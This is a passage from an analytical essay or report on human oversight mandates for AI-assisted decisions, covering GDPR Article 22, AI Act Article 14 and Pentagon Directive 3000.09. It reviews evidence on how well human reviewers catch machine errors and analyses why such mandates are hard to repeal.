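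Many people hesitate to let AI even assist with decisions about jobs and prison. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 34 percent would let AI help with hiring and 26 percent with parole, but not make the final decision. All of these surveys are American, and none included questions about Article 22 or the AI Act.

Coglianese suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may in time give way to calls for AI to make them. Competition between countries may change opinion sooner. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 48 percent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 percent supported it, but opinions changed when the question supposed that another country was already working on them, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025).

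## How well human overseers perform

Most respondents in the Quinnipiac survey wanted people to read medical scans alongside a more accurate AI. This helps only if the readers correct more mistakes than they introduce. Researchers have tested this with doctors, recruiters, judges and loan officers. On average, people decide better with a machine's help than without it, but the pair does worse than the better of the two would alone.

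Most experiments compare people who have an AI with people who don't. A bank could use the results to decide whether to buy AI software for its loan officers. To learn whether the bank still needs the loan officers, researchers must also measure how well the software performs alone, and many don't.

### Too much trust and too little

An overseer with automation bias may act on a wrong output despite evidence against it, or miss a problem because the software raised no alarm. Radiologists make both errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Very experienced readers gave the correct rating 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers fell from 80 percent to 20. The experiment probably exaggerates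 the danger, because the researchers made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, far more than a real product would, and no patient's health depended on the answers. In another study, ten British readers looked for cancers that an AI had failed to flag. They found a median of 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work. Employers can also make disagreeing with an AI more work than agreeing with it. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study of a benefits tool called Avola, someone from a civil society group raised the possibility that caseworkers who disagree with the tool must write a report justifying themselves, which quality-control staff then check.

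Overseers can also reject correct outputs, which researchers call algorithm aversion when the cause is distrust of machines. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, reports a trial in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations only 70 percent of the time. But a high override rate does not by itself show that oversight is poor, since the review also cites a study in which some of the judges outperformed the algorithm.

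### The arithmetic of review

Whether review reduces errors depends on three numbers. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Then

error rate after review = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The term *e*(1 − *c*) covers the machine's errors that the reviewer misses, and (1 − *e*)*f* covers the new errors that the reviewer adds. Suppose a loan officer catches half of the software's errors and wrongly overturns only one correct decision in a hundred. For 10,000 decisions, the results are:

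| Machine's error rate | Errors before review | Errors caught | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 500 | 90 | 590 |
| 2% | 200 | 100 | 98 | 198 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 25 | about 100 | about 125 |

When the software's error rate is 10 percent, the officer is very useful. At 2 percent she barely helps, lowering the rate only to 1.98 percent. At 0.5 percent she raises it to about 1.25 percent, more than double the software's rate alone. She is equally skilled in all three cases, but better software leaves her fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions to wrongly overturn.

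Suppose software decides a fraction *e* of cases wrongly, and a human reviewer overturns a fraction *c* of its wrong decisions and a fraction *f* of its right ones. Review reduces errors only if *c*/*f* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. When the software is wrong 2 percent of the time, the reviewer must be more than 49 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. At 0.5 percent, she must be more than 199 times as likely. A review mandate that improves decisions when lawmakers adopt it can therefore make them worse ten years later, once the software is more accurate, even if the reviewers do nothing differently.

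Reviewers should therefore also spend their time where errors are common. Article 22 directs them there to some extent, because people who contest a refusal are more likely than others to have been wrongly refused. If 10 percent of contested refusals are wrong, the officer in the table cuts the error rate to 5.9 percent. But she may also be more lenient when someone is pleading with her, which would raise *f*. Huq had this worry about appeals.

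*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 46 physicians answered written questions about skin disease, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

But the published counts imply that the AI alone was right about 87.5 percent of the time on the same questions. Treated as reviewers of the AI, the physicians reached the right answer in about 34 percent of the cases it got wrong, and a wrong answer in about 10 percent of the cases it got right. Under the formula, the error rate rises from 12.5 percent for the AI alone to about 17 percent after review. The AI ran on Llama-4 Scout, not an especially strong model. With GPT-5, the same system scored 93 percent on a larger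 set of such questions, so the physicians would have had fewer errors to catch. They might have done better in a clinic, because a doctor who examines a patient can learn things that a written question leaves out.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts every error equally. Suppose hospital software proposes 10,000 drug doses and gets 50 wrong, 49 of them slightly and one fatally. A pharmacist who stops the fatal dose is worth having even if she also changes 100 correct doses to slightly worse ones. This is a good argument for review where a rare error would be catastrophic, but it depends on the pharmacist noticing the fatal dose. If she catches only half of all errors and the fatal one is no easier to spot, she has a 50% chance of stopping it. Evidence that reviewers catch grave errors more often than ordinary ones would strengthen the case for a mandate.

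The formula also assumes a stable error rate. A faulty update can make software wrong about thousands of similar people on the same day, whereas a hundred loan officers will rarely all make the same mistake at once. If the software's error rate jumped from 0.5 to 20 percent, the officer in the table, who adds errors at the lower rate, would cut the rate to about 11 percent. A bank might sensibly accept slightly worse decisions in normal times in exchange for protection against such failures.

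People who review one case at a time may still not notice such a failure. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before independent researchers evaluated it. The researchers found that it missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false, according to Sánchez. Each clinician saw one alert at a time and could not judge how well the model performed across a hospital. An analyst who compared its alerts with patients' outcomes every month would probably have found the fault sooner than a doctor at the bedside.

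Review might also deter carelessness and fraud. A company may test its software more thoroughly if it expects reviewers to record the mistakes, and a fraudster who has worked out what the software looks for may still fear a person. Deterrence would lower *e* itself, so comparing error rates before and after review would miss the benefit. An experiment that lasts one afternoon cannot measure this effect, so its size is largely a guess.

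Finally, the three numbers can affect one another. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, argues that people have less reason to stay attentive as an AI improves, so a better AI can make the combined result worse. He tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters who reviewed 44 résumés. If he is right, people catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, and the last row of the table overstates the reviewer's performance.

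Overseers' skills may also fade as they come to rely on AI. At four Polish endoscopy centers, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies done without AI before the centers began using it routinely, and in 22.4 percent of those done without it afterward. Sánchez treats this as only an early signal, because the study compared two three-month periods and other things may have changed between them. If the effect is real, people who serve mainly as a backup to AI will gradually get worse at that role.

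### Green's survey and the meta-analyses

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) was among the first papers to compare the mandates systematically with this kind of evidence. Green collected 41 laws, bills and official policies. Twenty of them restricted solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does. Another 14 stressed that officials were free to overrule the algorithm, and seven demanded that oversight be "meaningful." Green concluded that people cannot reliably provide the protection any of these policies promise. Police in London, for example, judged a live facial recognition system's matches correct at three times the true rate. American judges often overruled recommendations to release defendants, and were frequently harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

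Green also complained that oversight mandates make bad software easier to adopt. An agency can praise an algorithm for being more accurate than its staff, then point to the staff as the safeguard when critics find faults. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the city's police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. Yet the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green recommends that agencies improve an algorithm that needs constant correction or stop using it.

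Green chose which studies to discuss, so the selection could be one-sided. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reduces that risk because it is a meta-analysis, combining every study that met criteria set in advance. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and measured differences in standard deviations so that experiments with different scoring systems could be compared. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better.

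The average combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI, the pair outperformed people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. In one set of experiments, people classified bird photographs with 81 percent accuracy, the AI with 73 percent, and the two together with 90 percent. At detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI again scored 73 percent, but people scored 55 percent and the two together 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI.

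Human review seems to help most where the machine performs worse than the human, and few people would want to remove them there. Mandates become disputed once the machine performs better, and in those cases adding a person has tended to lower performance. This is a problem for anyone who defends a mandate solely for its effect on results.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI. They used AI agents to find and code studies, and by October 26, 2026 had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53 standard deviations) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (by 0.35). Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, however, and individual results varied widely, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job.

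In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Article 14 also permits decisions to take effect while a person watches for problems, but the meta-analyses provide much less evidence about how well people do that.

### Doctors and recruiters

Medicine has produced the most careful trials. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but a newer trial had a similar result. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors in a 2026 randomized trial made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, yet were not clearly better than the AI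 alone.

Doctors trained to evaluate AI output critically can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which all 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on this skill. Half of them could consult ChatGPT suggestions that contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and the other half could consult unaltered suggestions. The first group scored 73.3 percent and the second 84.9 percent. The suggestions were optional, but about 70 percent of the doctors used them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The course may still have helped, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

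The harm from automation bias depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists judging tissue samples switched to the AI's answer in 67 of 560 assessments, and 38 of those switches turned a right judgment into a wrong one. Time pressure did not make such errors more frequent, but it seemed to make them larger. Results were much better in the lung pathology trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings, and pathologists did worse after seeing its answer in just 32.

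*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment on hiring and lending that the European Commission's research center designed with Articles 14 and 22 in mind. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Some worked alone, some had support from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had support from a "generic" AI that favored men and Germans.

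The professionals followed the two AIs about equally often. Even when the AI clearly favored one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. The generic AI's bias still shifted their choices against women and Italians. With the fair AI, they sometimes introduced discrimination of their own by overriding its advice to pick the kind of applicant they preferred. In its summary of the experiment, the EU Policy Lab (2025) accepts that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

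People followed the AI far more often in a University of Washington experiment, where they chose three of five job candidates to interview (HCAMag, *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*). Without AI, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. With a racially biased AI, they picked the candidates it favored up to 90 percent of the time, according to *BiasLab* (2026). The two experiments used different tasks and different people, so a regulator would have to measure how a company's recruiters behave, which is hard to predict from either experiment.

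### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence for replacing part of the human work with AI comes from breast screening. In Sweden's program, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to a procedure in which an AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Only one radiologist read about 90 percent of the examinations, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

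The radiologists' reading work fell by 44 percent. Screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers with the AI and 73.8 percent without it, with the same rate of false alarms. The trial's main measure was the rate of cancers that appeared between screenings, which include tumors the readers had missed. This rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial only had to show that the AI group's rate was no more than 20 percent higher. It narrowly did so, since the data were compatible with a rate up to 18 percent higher. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

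The procedure moved human effort away from mammograms that were very unlikely to show cancer and kept two readers for the riskiest. The trial would support relaxing a two-reader rule to require only one reader for most women. It cannot show that radiologists are unnecessary, because a person read every mammogram. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports on a different trial, ScreenTrustCAD, that assessed AI alone. The AI found about 98 percent as many cancers as two radiologists did, close enough to meet the trial's standard.

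Evidence of this kind also becomes outdated quickly. The Swedish trial used version 1.7 of its software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* later reported that version 2.1 gave the top risk score to 93.5 percent of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1 percent for the older version. The newer version is probably safer, but the trial did not test it.

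### Whether better design would help

Defenders of oversight can reply that these experiments mostly show that bad oversight fails. Many gave participants a score and a few seconds to agree or disagree with it, which no regulator would call meaningful oversight. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that much of the evidence for automation bias came from online workers who were paid by the task and had no stake in the result. In studies where experts did work close to their real jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. This objection is fair for the older experiments, but it doesn't account for the results for doctors, radiologists and recruiters.

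There is also direct evidence that design matters. In the 2026 meta-analysis, humans and AI together did better when they divided the work than when both did all of it, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this is a correlation. The Swedish trial divided the work in this way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues more generally that oversight is "an organisational design problem" before it is a matter of what appears on the screen.

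Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which some loan evaluators could see the main reasons behind an algorithm's recommendation. They did not disagree with the algorithm much more often than evaluators who could not, but they chose better moments to do so, typically when its reasons contradicted one another. Together, the evaluators and the algorithm did better than either alone, mainly by approving qualified borrowers whom the algorithm would have refused. Evaluators who disagreed too often made the decisions worse.

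*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that officers handling small-business loans raised profits further above what the AI's recommendations would have earned when they collected and used "soft" information, which does not fit easily into a form, such as the Lyon applicant's parental leave. They added less when they were tired or distrusted the algorithm.

Showing reviewers an AI's reasons is not always enough for them to catch its errors. In the skin disease study, physicians who had the right answer kept it in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought a cited source supported the AI's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no such support. An explanation seems to help reviewers who can check it against something else, and to mislead those who can only judge whether it sounds convincing.

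The best case for human oversight comes from American child protection, where teams of social workers decide within minutes which reports of abuse to investigate. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 4,681 cases. For some families, the teams could consult an algorithm that scored each child's risk of removal from home. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21 percent among those children, although the teams investigated no more families than before. The teams did not simply follow the scores. Their notes suggest that the tool freed them to concentrate on recent changes in a family, which the algorithm could not take into account.

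This arrangement was well designed by most standards, since the workers had information of their own, discussed each case in a group and kept full authority. Even so, Grimon and Mills could not show conclusively that the workers were needed. The teams did slightly better than the estimated results for the algorithm alone, which rested on assumptions in its favor, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. A direct test was impossible because the law sets conditions for opening an investigation that a high score does not always meet. Oversight mandates can create the same difficulty. Where the law requires a person in every decision, researchers cannot lawfully run a trial without one to measure what the person adds.

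## What makes these mandates hard to remove

A mandate that prevents researchers from running a trial without human oversight makes repeal harder to argue for, because nobody can collect the evidence. Legislative procedure, constitutional law, trade and politics can also stand in the way. These obstacles protect Article 22 of the GDPR far better than they protect the Pentagon's directive.

### What entrenchment means

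*Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) defines entrenchment as something having made political change more difficult than it otherwise would or should be. Applying this definition requires a standard for how difficult change ordinarily is, and lawyers use two. They call a rule entrenched if it is harder to remove than it was to adopt, or if it survives even though a current majority would not keep it. A statute that passed with 51 of 100 votes but needs 67 to be repealed could meet both standards.

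A rule can last a long time without being entrenched. Laws against murder persist because nearly everyone wants them, and a legislature would pass them again at once if they were missing. Levinson and Sachs contrast these laws with Social Security, the American public pension. On the usual view, today's majority might not enact the program in its present form, but the people it benefits have become a powerful group that defends it. President Franklin Roosevelt intended this, and boasted that "no damn politician" could ever scrap it. Levinson and Sachs add that this view may be wrong, and Social Security may simply have stayed popular.

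How hard an oversight mandate is to remove can have little to do with how popular it is. Directive 3000.09 is the easiest of the three mandates to change, even though most people in the American surveys wanted a human to decide about lethal force. Article 22 is much harder to change, though probably few Europeans have heard of it.

A rule may also last because it works. If loan officers keep catching more errors than they add, lawmakers who keep the review requirement are responding to evidence. An observer can distinguish this from entrenchment only when the evidence changes. Once the software improves so much that reviewers do more harm than good, lawmakers who cared only about results would repeal the requirement unless something stopped them.

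A rule can be entrenched and still be reversible. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would affect its guarantee of human dignity, however large the majority, but no oversight mandate has such protection. American legislatures are not allowed to pass a statute that cannot be repealed.

Levinson and Sachs distinguish formal entrenchment, which works through legal rules such as supermajorities, from functional entrenchment, which works through politics. To protect its climate policy, a coalition could seek a constitutional amendment, or it could create tradable emissions permits, which would give the companies holding them a reason to fight repeal. Courts restrict some formal methods and mostly ignore functional ones, although both can have the same effect.

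### Veto points

George Tsebelis gave the standard account of formal obstacles to changing policy in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is a person or body whose agreement a change requires, and a veto point is a stage of law-making where one of them can block it. Tsebelis argued that policies are harder to change when there are more veto players, when they are more divided from one another, and when each is more united internally.

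Repeal is harder when more bodies must agree to it. For example, if each of three bodies independently has a 60 percent chance of favoring repeal, the chance that all three favor it is only about 22 percent (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). The actual chance is usually higher because the same parties tend to hold power in several bodies.

Disagreement among lawmakers can matter even more, because it can preserve a rule that none of them wants. Suppose EU law required people to review 60 percent of automated refusals. The Commission would prefer 30 percent, the Council 50 and Parliament 70, and each accepts only a figure closer to its own preference than 60. Parliament then blocks any cut, and the Commission and the Council block any increase, so the rule stays at 60 percent. If new evidence persuaded Parliament that 40 percent was enough, all three would prefer 50 percent to 60, and the law could change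 under the same procedure.

The Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act and a data protection package in the same month, November 2025, and both fall under the same procedure. The EU amended the AI Act in about eight months, but the Council took until October 2026 to agree its position on the data package. Parliament's position is due in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the package, according to *Data Privacy Ranking*, a GDPR-OMNIBUS site that rates them on privacy. The AI Act amendments moved faster partly because a deadline was approaching, but the data package also divides the institutions more deeply.

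A veto point can have an effect long before a final vote. The Commission's package would have loosened Article 22, but the first compromise draft in the Council left that change out, which EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

Veto points also make new mandates harder to adopt. In late October 2026, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include such rules in the annual defense act.

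### Three changes, step by step

To delete Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU would have to take these steps:

1. The Commission proposes the deletion. Parliament and the Council can ask for a proposal but cannot force the Commission to make one.
2. The Commission consults the EU's data protection supervisor, and national parliaments have eight weeks to object that the matter belongs at national level. Enough objections oblige the Commission to reconsider, but not to give up.
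3. Parliament approves the text, at first reading by a majority of the votes cast.
4. The Council approves the same text by a qualified majority, which means at least 55 percent of the member states (15 of 27) with at least 65 percent of the EU's population.
5. If Parliament and the Council disagree, they hold a second reading and then try to settle their differences in a joint committee. If that fails, Article 22 stays.
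6. The presidents of Parliament and the Council sign the new regulation, and the EU publishes it in its Official Journal.

The CJEU could still annul the deletion if someone brought a case and the Court found that it violated higher law. Negotiators for the three institutions usually agree on a text in private talks, known as trilogues, before the formal votes.

The population rule gives large countries a lot of power. Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position on the data package. Together they have about 21 percent of the EU's population, and blocking a text takes at least four states with more than 35 percent of the population. If France had joined them, the four would have had about 36 percent and could have stopped the package.

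If lawmakers repealed Article 22 of the GDPR, they would also have to rewrite the parts of the regulation that refer to it, including those on what companies must tell people about automated decisions. Similar rules for the police and for the EU's own institutions would remain in force because they are in separate EU laws.

Changing Directive 3000.09 today is much simpler:

1. Officials draft a new text, and other offices in the department comment on it.
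2. The department's lawyers review it.
3. The deputy secretary of defense signs it.
4. The secretary notifies the defense committees of Congress within 30 days.

Nobody outside the executive branch can veto the change. One official's signature is enough to create or end the directive, so it isn't entrenched by either standard. It may even be easier to remove than public support would justify, given how many Americans want human control over lethal force. But having few veto points doesn't guarantee speed, since no new version was public three months after the president's deadline.

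If Congress wrote the directive's standard and reviews into law, as the Senate's draft defense act would, removing them would take a new statute:

1. A committee or a member of Congress puts the repeal into a bill, probably the next annual defense act.
2. The House passes the bill by a majority.
3. The Senate passes it, usually after 60 of the 100 senators have voted to end debate.
4. Both chambers approve identical wording.
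5. The president signs it, or two-thirds of each chamber override a veto.

Codification would therefore replace one veto player with three. Repealing the rule would be no harder than enacting it, because Congress would use the same procedure for both. Opponents could also try each year to add a repeal to a defense act that many members are reluctant to vote down. Codification would mainly shift the burden of passing a new law from the standard's defenders, who now need one to protect it from the department, to its opponents, who would need one to repeal it.

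Repealing Article 22 of the GDPR would likewise require the same procedure the EU used to adopt it, which took more than four years, from January 2012 to April 2016. If Article 22 has become harder to remove than it was to adopt, the cause must be something other than the procedure.

### An anchor in the EU Charter

The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights may make human oversight mandates hard to remove, although its article on data protection doesn't mention human decisions. The Charter ranks with the EU treaties, so changing it would take the agreement of all 27 member states and ratification in each. Article 8 guarantees the protection of personal data, including fair processing, a right to see and correct one's data, and supervision by an independent authority. Deleting Article 22 of the GDPR would not contradict that wording.

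The CJEU has derived a requirement of human review from the Charter in at least one field. *Opinion 1/15* (2017) concerned a planned agreement to send air passengers' data to Canada, where software would compare it with databases and risk criteria. The Court held that a person must individually re-examine any match before the authorities act against the passenger, because automated analysis necessarily has some margin of error. Since this reason depends on accuracy, a government might one day argue that the software had become more accurate than a human.

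A wrongful loan refusal is usually less serious than detention at a border, and the CJEU has not decided whether the Charter requires human review of decisions by private companies. The Charter's protection of human review is therefore fairly firm for security screening but uncertain for credit and hiring. Even uncertain protection may lead lawmakers to keep a safeguard rather than risk the Court annulling its repeal. If the Court extended its reasoning to loans, Article 22 of the GDPR would become harder to remove than it was to adopt, because an ordinary regulation could no longer abolish its core.

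Directive 3000.09 has no such anchor, since the US Constitution contains nothing comparable on weapons.

### Path dependence and compliance spending

An early choice can also become hard to reverse, which social scientists call path dependence. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) illustrates this with an urn that holds one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it along with another of the same color, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red again rises from one half to two thirds. But once 60 of 100 balls are red, drawing another red one raises the chance only from 60 to 60.4 percent. The early draws, which are largely a matter of luck, therefore have the most influence on the final mix of colors.

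Chance may have shaped Article 22 as well, since it descends from a French law prompted by a newspaper's revelations. If the Commission had started from a law about accuracy, European banks might now have to prove that their software works instead of offering human review. Pierson warns that a society may get locked into an option that serves it worse in the long run than the one it passed over.

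In Pierson's narrower sense of path dependence, a path must become harder to leave over time. Compliance spending contributes less to this than it might seem. Suppose a bank spent €2 million to set up a review department and spends €1 million a year to run it. Repeal would save the bank €1 million a year, and it can't recover the €2 million either way, so its past spending gives it no reason to defend the rule. It might still defend the rule if it hopes the annual cost will burden smaller rivals more.

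Technical standards reduce what companies would gain from the repeal of an oversight mandate. Once makers of CV software share a proven design for alerts and override buttons, for example, each can comply more cheaply. Article 14 of the AI Act has had little time to benefit from this, because its oversight standard is unfinished and its duties have not begun.

There is little sign that compliance spending has led companies to defend the rules. According to Rudl, businesses welcomed the Commission's plans to deregulate data protection, while unions, consumer organizations and many civil society groups opposed them.

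### The defenders that a law creates

Social Security pays its beneficiaries every month, so they know what they would lose. Applicants helped by Article 22 may never find out that it helped them, and they are unlikely to form a lobby.

The GDPR has more influential defenders in the authorities that enforce it. *Superstatutory Entrenchment* (2011) examines a theory by the legal scholars William Eskridge and John Ferejohn that successful social movements produce landmark laws, which become entrenched together with the agencies that carry them out. The GDPR fits this description fairly well. It created the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national authorities sit. White reports that when the Commission proposed a narrower definition of personal data, the Board and the EU's data protection supervisor objected in a joint opinion, which supported the member states' own opposition.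 An agency's interest in survival may strengthen such objections, since a narrower law would leave it with less to enforce.

*The Digital Omnibus*, by the campaign network EDRi, presents the Council's retreat on Article 22 as a sign that policymakers were listening to civil society, academics and data protection authorities. This account is plausible because the same draft removed several other changes these groups had opposed, although campaigners have a reason to overestimate their influence and governments may have had other objections.

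### Copies abroad and conditions of trade

Other countries have adopted similar rules. China's 2021 data protection law lets people refuse certain important decisions that software makes alone, and South Korea has given people a comparable right since 2024. A European bank with customers in Seoul would have to keep some of its procedures for them even if the EU repealed Article 22, so repeal would save it less. The effect is probably modest, because a bank can easily treat customers differently in each country.

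A country can also weaken its copy of a law while the original stays the same. Brazil's 2018 law gave people a right to have a natural person review automated decisions. In 2019 Brazil removed the reference to a natural person but kept the right to a review, which software could now carry out.

Trade gives some countries a stronger reason to keep the limits on solely automated decisions that they copied from EU law. Under the GDPR, the European Commission can decide that a country outside the EU protects personal data well enough for companies to send it there freely. Without this "adequacy decision", companies usually need special contracts or other safeguards. The EU's Court of Justice requires protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, and the EU's guidelines for assessing it include limits on solely automated decisions. A country that abolished those limits would give critics a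 reason to challenge its adequacy status.

But the Commission considers a country's law as a whole, so one weaker rule does not necessarily prevent an adequacy decision. The British Parliament passed its looser version of Article 22 in June 2025, and the Commission renewed the UK's adequacy decisions that December. The adequacy requirement therefore seems to discourage repeal more than loosening. It also applies only to countries outside the EU. If the EU repealed Article 22 itself, it could hardly expect other countries to keep an equivalent.

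### Who has to prove what

The EU adopted Article 22 of the GDPR because of worries about automated decisions, without first testing whether human reviewers make better ones. Anyone who now proposes weakening it must explain why nobody will lose protection.

The wording of the current proposals reflects this burden. A draft recital in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026) describes the changes to the GDPR as simplification "whilst preserving the same level of data protection." Delegated acts under the AI Act must meet a similar condition. Germany, which voted against the Council's position on the data package, had wanted the Commission to assess the likely effects beforehand, according to Rudl.

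Lawmakers can write such a recital without proving that it is true, so the burden is more political than legal. But the recital gives opponents a promise to quote, and it can weaken a reform because each objection about lost protection tends to produce another safeguard. In the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026), Denmark wrote that no single change to the Commission's proposal crossed a red line, but that the changes together left little simplification.

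Officials have reason to be cautious about removing a human review requirement, since the public may blame them for a wrongful decision made afterward but will seldom blame them for the cost of keeping the requirement.

The burden of proof is probably the clearest reason Article 22 is harder to remove than it was to adopt. Lawmakers could adopt it because of a reasonable worry, but critics need evidence to remove it, and the mandate itself can prevent them from getting the most useful kind.

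With Directive 3000.09, by contrast, those who want to keep a review may have to show that it is necessary, because the president's June 2026 memorandum favors speed.

### How often legislatures repeal laws

Most research on how long laws and public bodies last comes from the United States, and the survival rates it reports vary widely. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman found that 148 of the 175 federal organizations that existed in 1923 (85 percent) still existed in 1973. But in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), David Lewis found that 62 percent of the agencies created after 1946 had ended by 1997. Kaufman did not count organizations that began and ended between 1923 and 1973, which helps explain the gap. Both studies cover agencies, and a rule may be easier or harder to end than an office with staff.

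Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, examined major repeals by Congress from 1877 to 2012. They used survival analysis, a method from medical research that estimates how long patients live after a treatment, to estimate how long laws last before repeal (LegBranch, *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?*, 2015). Repeals came in bursts and were most common when the majority party was ideologically united and had returned to power after a long time in the minority.

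Even these conditions don't guarantee repeal. Republicans held more than fifty symbolic votes against the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law. But when they controlled both chambers and the White House in 2017, they failed to repeal most of it, according to the publisher's summary of Ragusa and Birkhead's *Congress in Reverse*. The symbolic votes carried little political risk because Obama would veto the bills, whereas repeal in 2017 would have taken insurance away from people who already had it.

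In *After Enactment*, Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) followed every federal domestic program that Congress created between 1971 and 2003. They found that a Congress was more likely to overhaul a program when its partisan makeup differed considerably from that of the Congress that had created the program.

Both findings suggest that statutes are repealed mainly because different people have come to power. If oversight mandates follow the same pattern, their survival could depend more on who holds the majority than on whether they prevent more errors than they cause. The comparison fits a codified Directive 3000.09 best. It fits Article 22 less well, because no single party controls the EU's institutions and Parliament cannot begin a repeal without the Commission.

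### When the text survives and the effect does not

Opponents may be able to weaken a rule without repealing it. In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004), the political scientist Jacob Hacker argued that American social programs had lost much of their effect even though Congress had left many of them formally intact. In a process Hacker called drift, changes in work and family life exposed people to new risks, and opponents only had to block attempts to update the programs.

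James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen placed drift among four kinds of gradual change in *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010). All four can affect oversight mandates:

| Kind of change | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Lawmakers replace the old rule | The UK put Article 22A in place of Article 22 |
| Layering | Lawmakers add new rules around the old one | Delegated acts can limit the AI Act's duties for some products while Article 14 keeps its wording |
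| Drift | The rule stays the same while circumstances change | Reviewers get more files and less time for each |
| Conversion | Officials apply the same words in a new way | Pentagon officials could accept less human involvement as "appropriate" |

Displacement removes the old text, while the other three can weaken a rule and leave its text in place. Suppose that in 2018 a bank had ten employees reviewing 100 automated refusals a day, with 48 minutes for each. By 2026 the same ten employees review 4,000 a day, with 72 seconds for each. Nobody has amended Article 22 or decided to weaken it. A regulator could object that the reviews are no longer meaningful, but only if it examined how the bank works.

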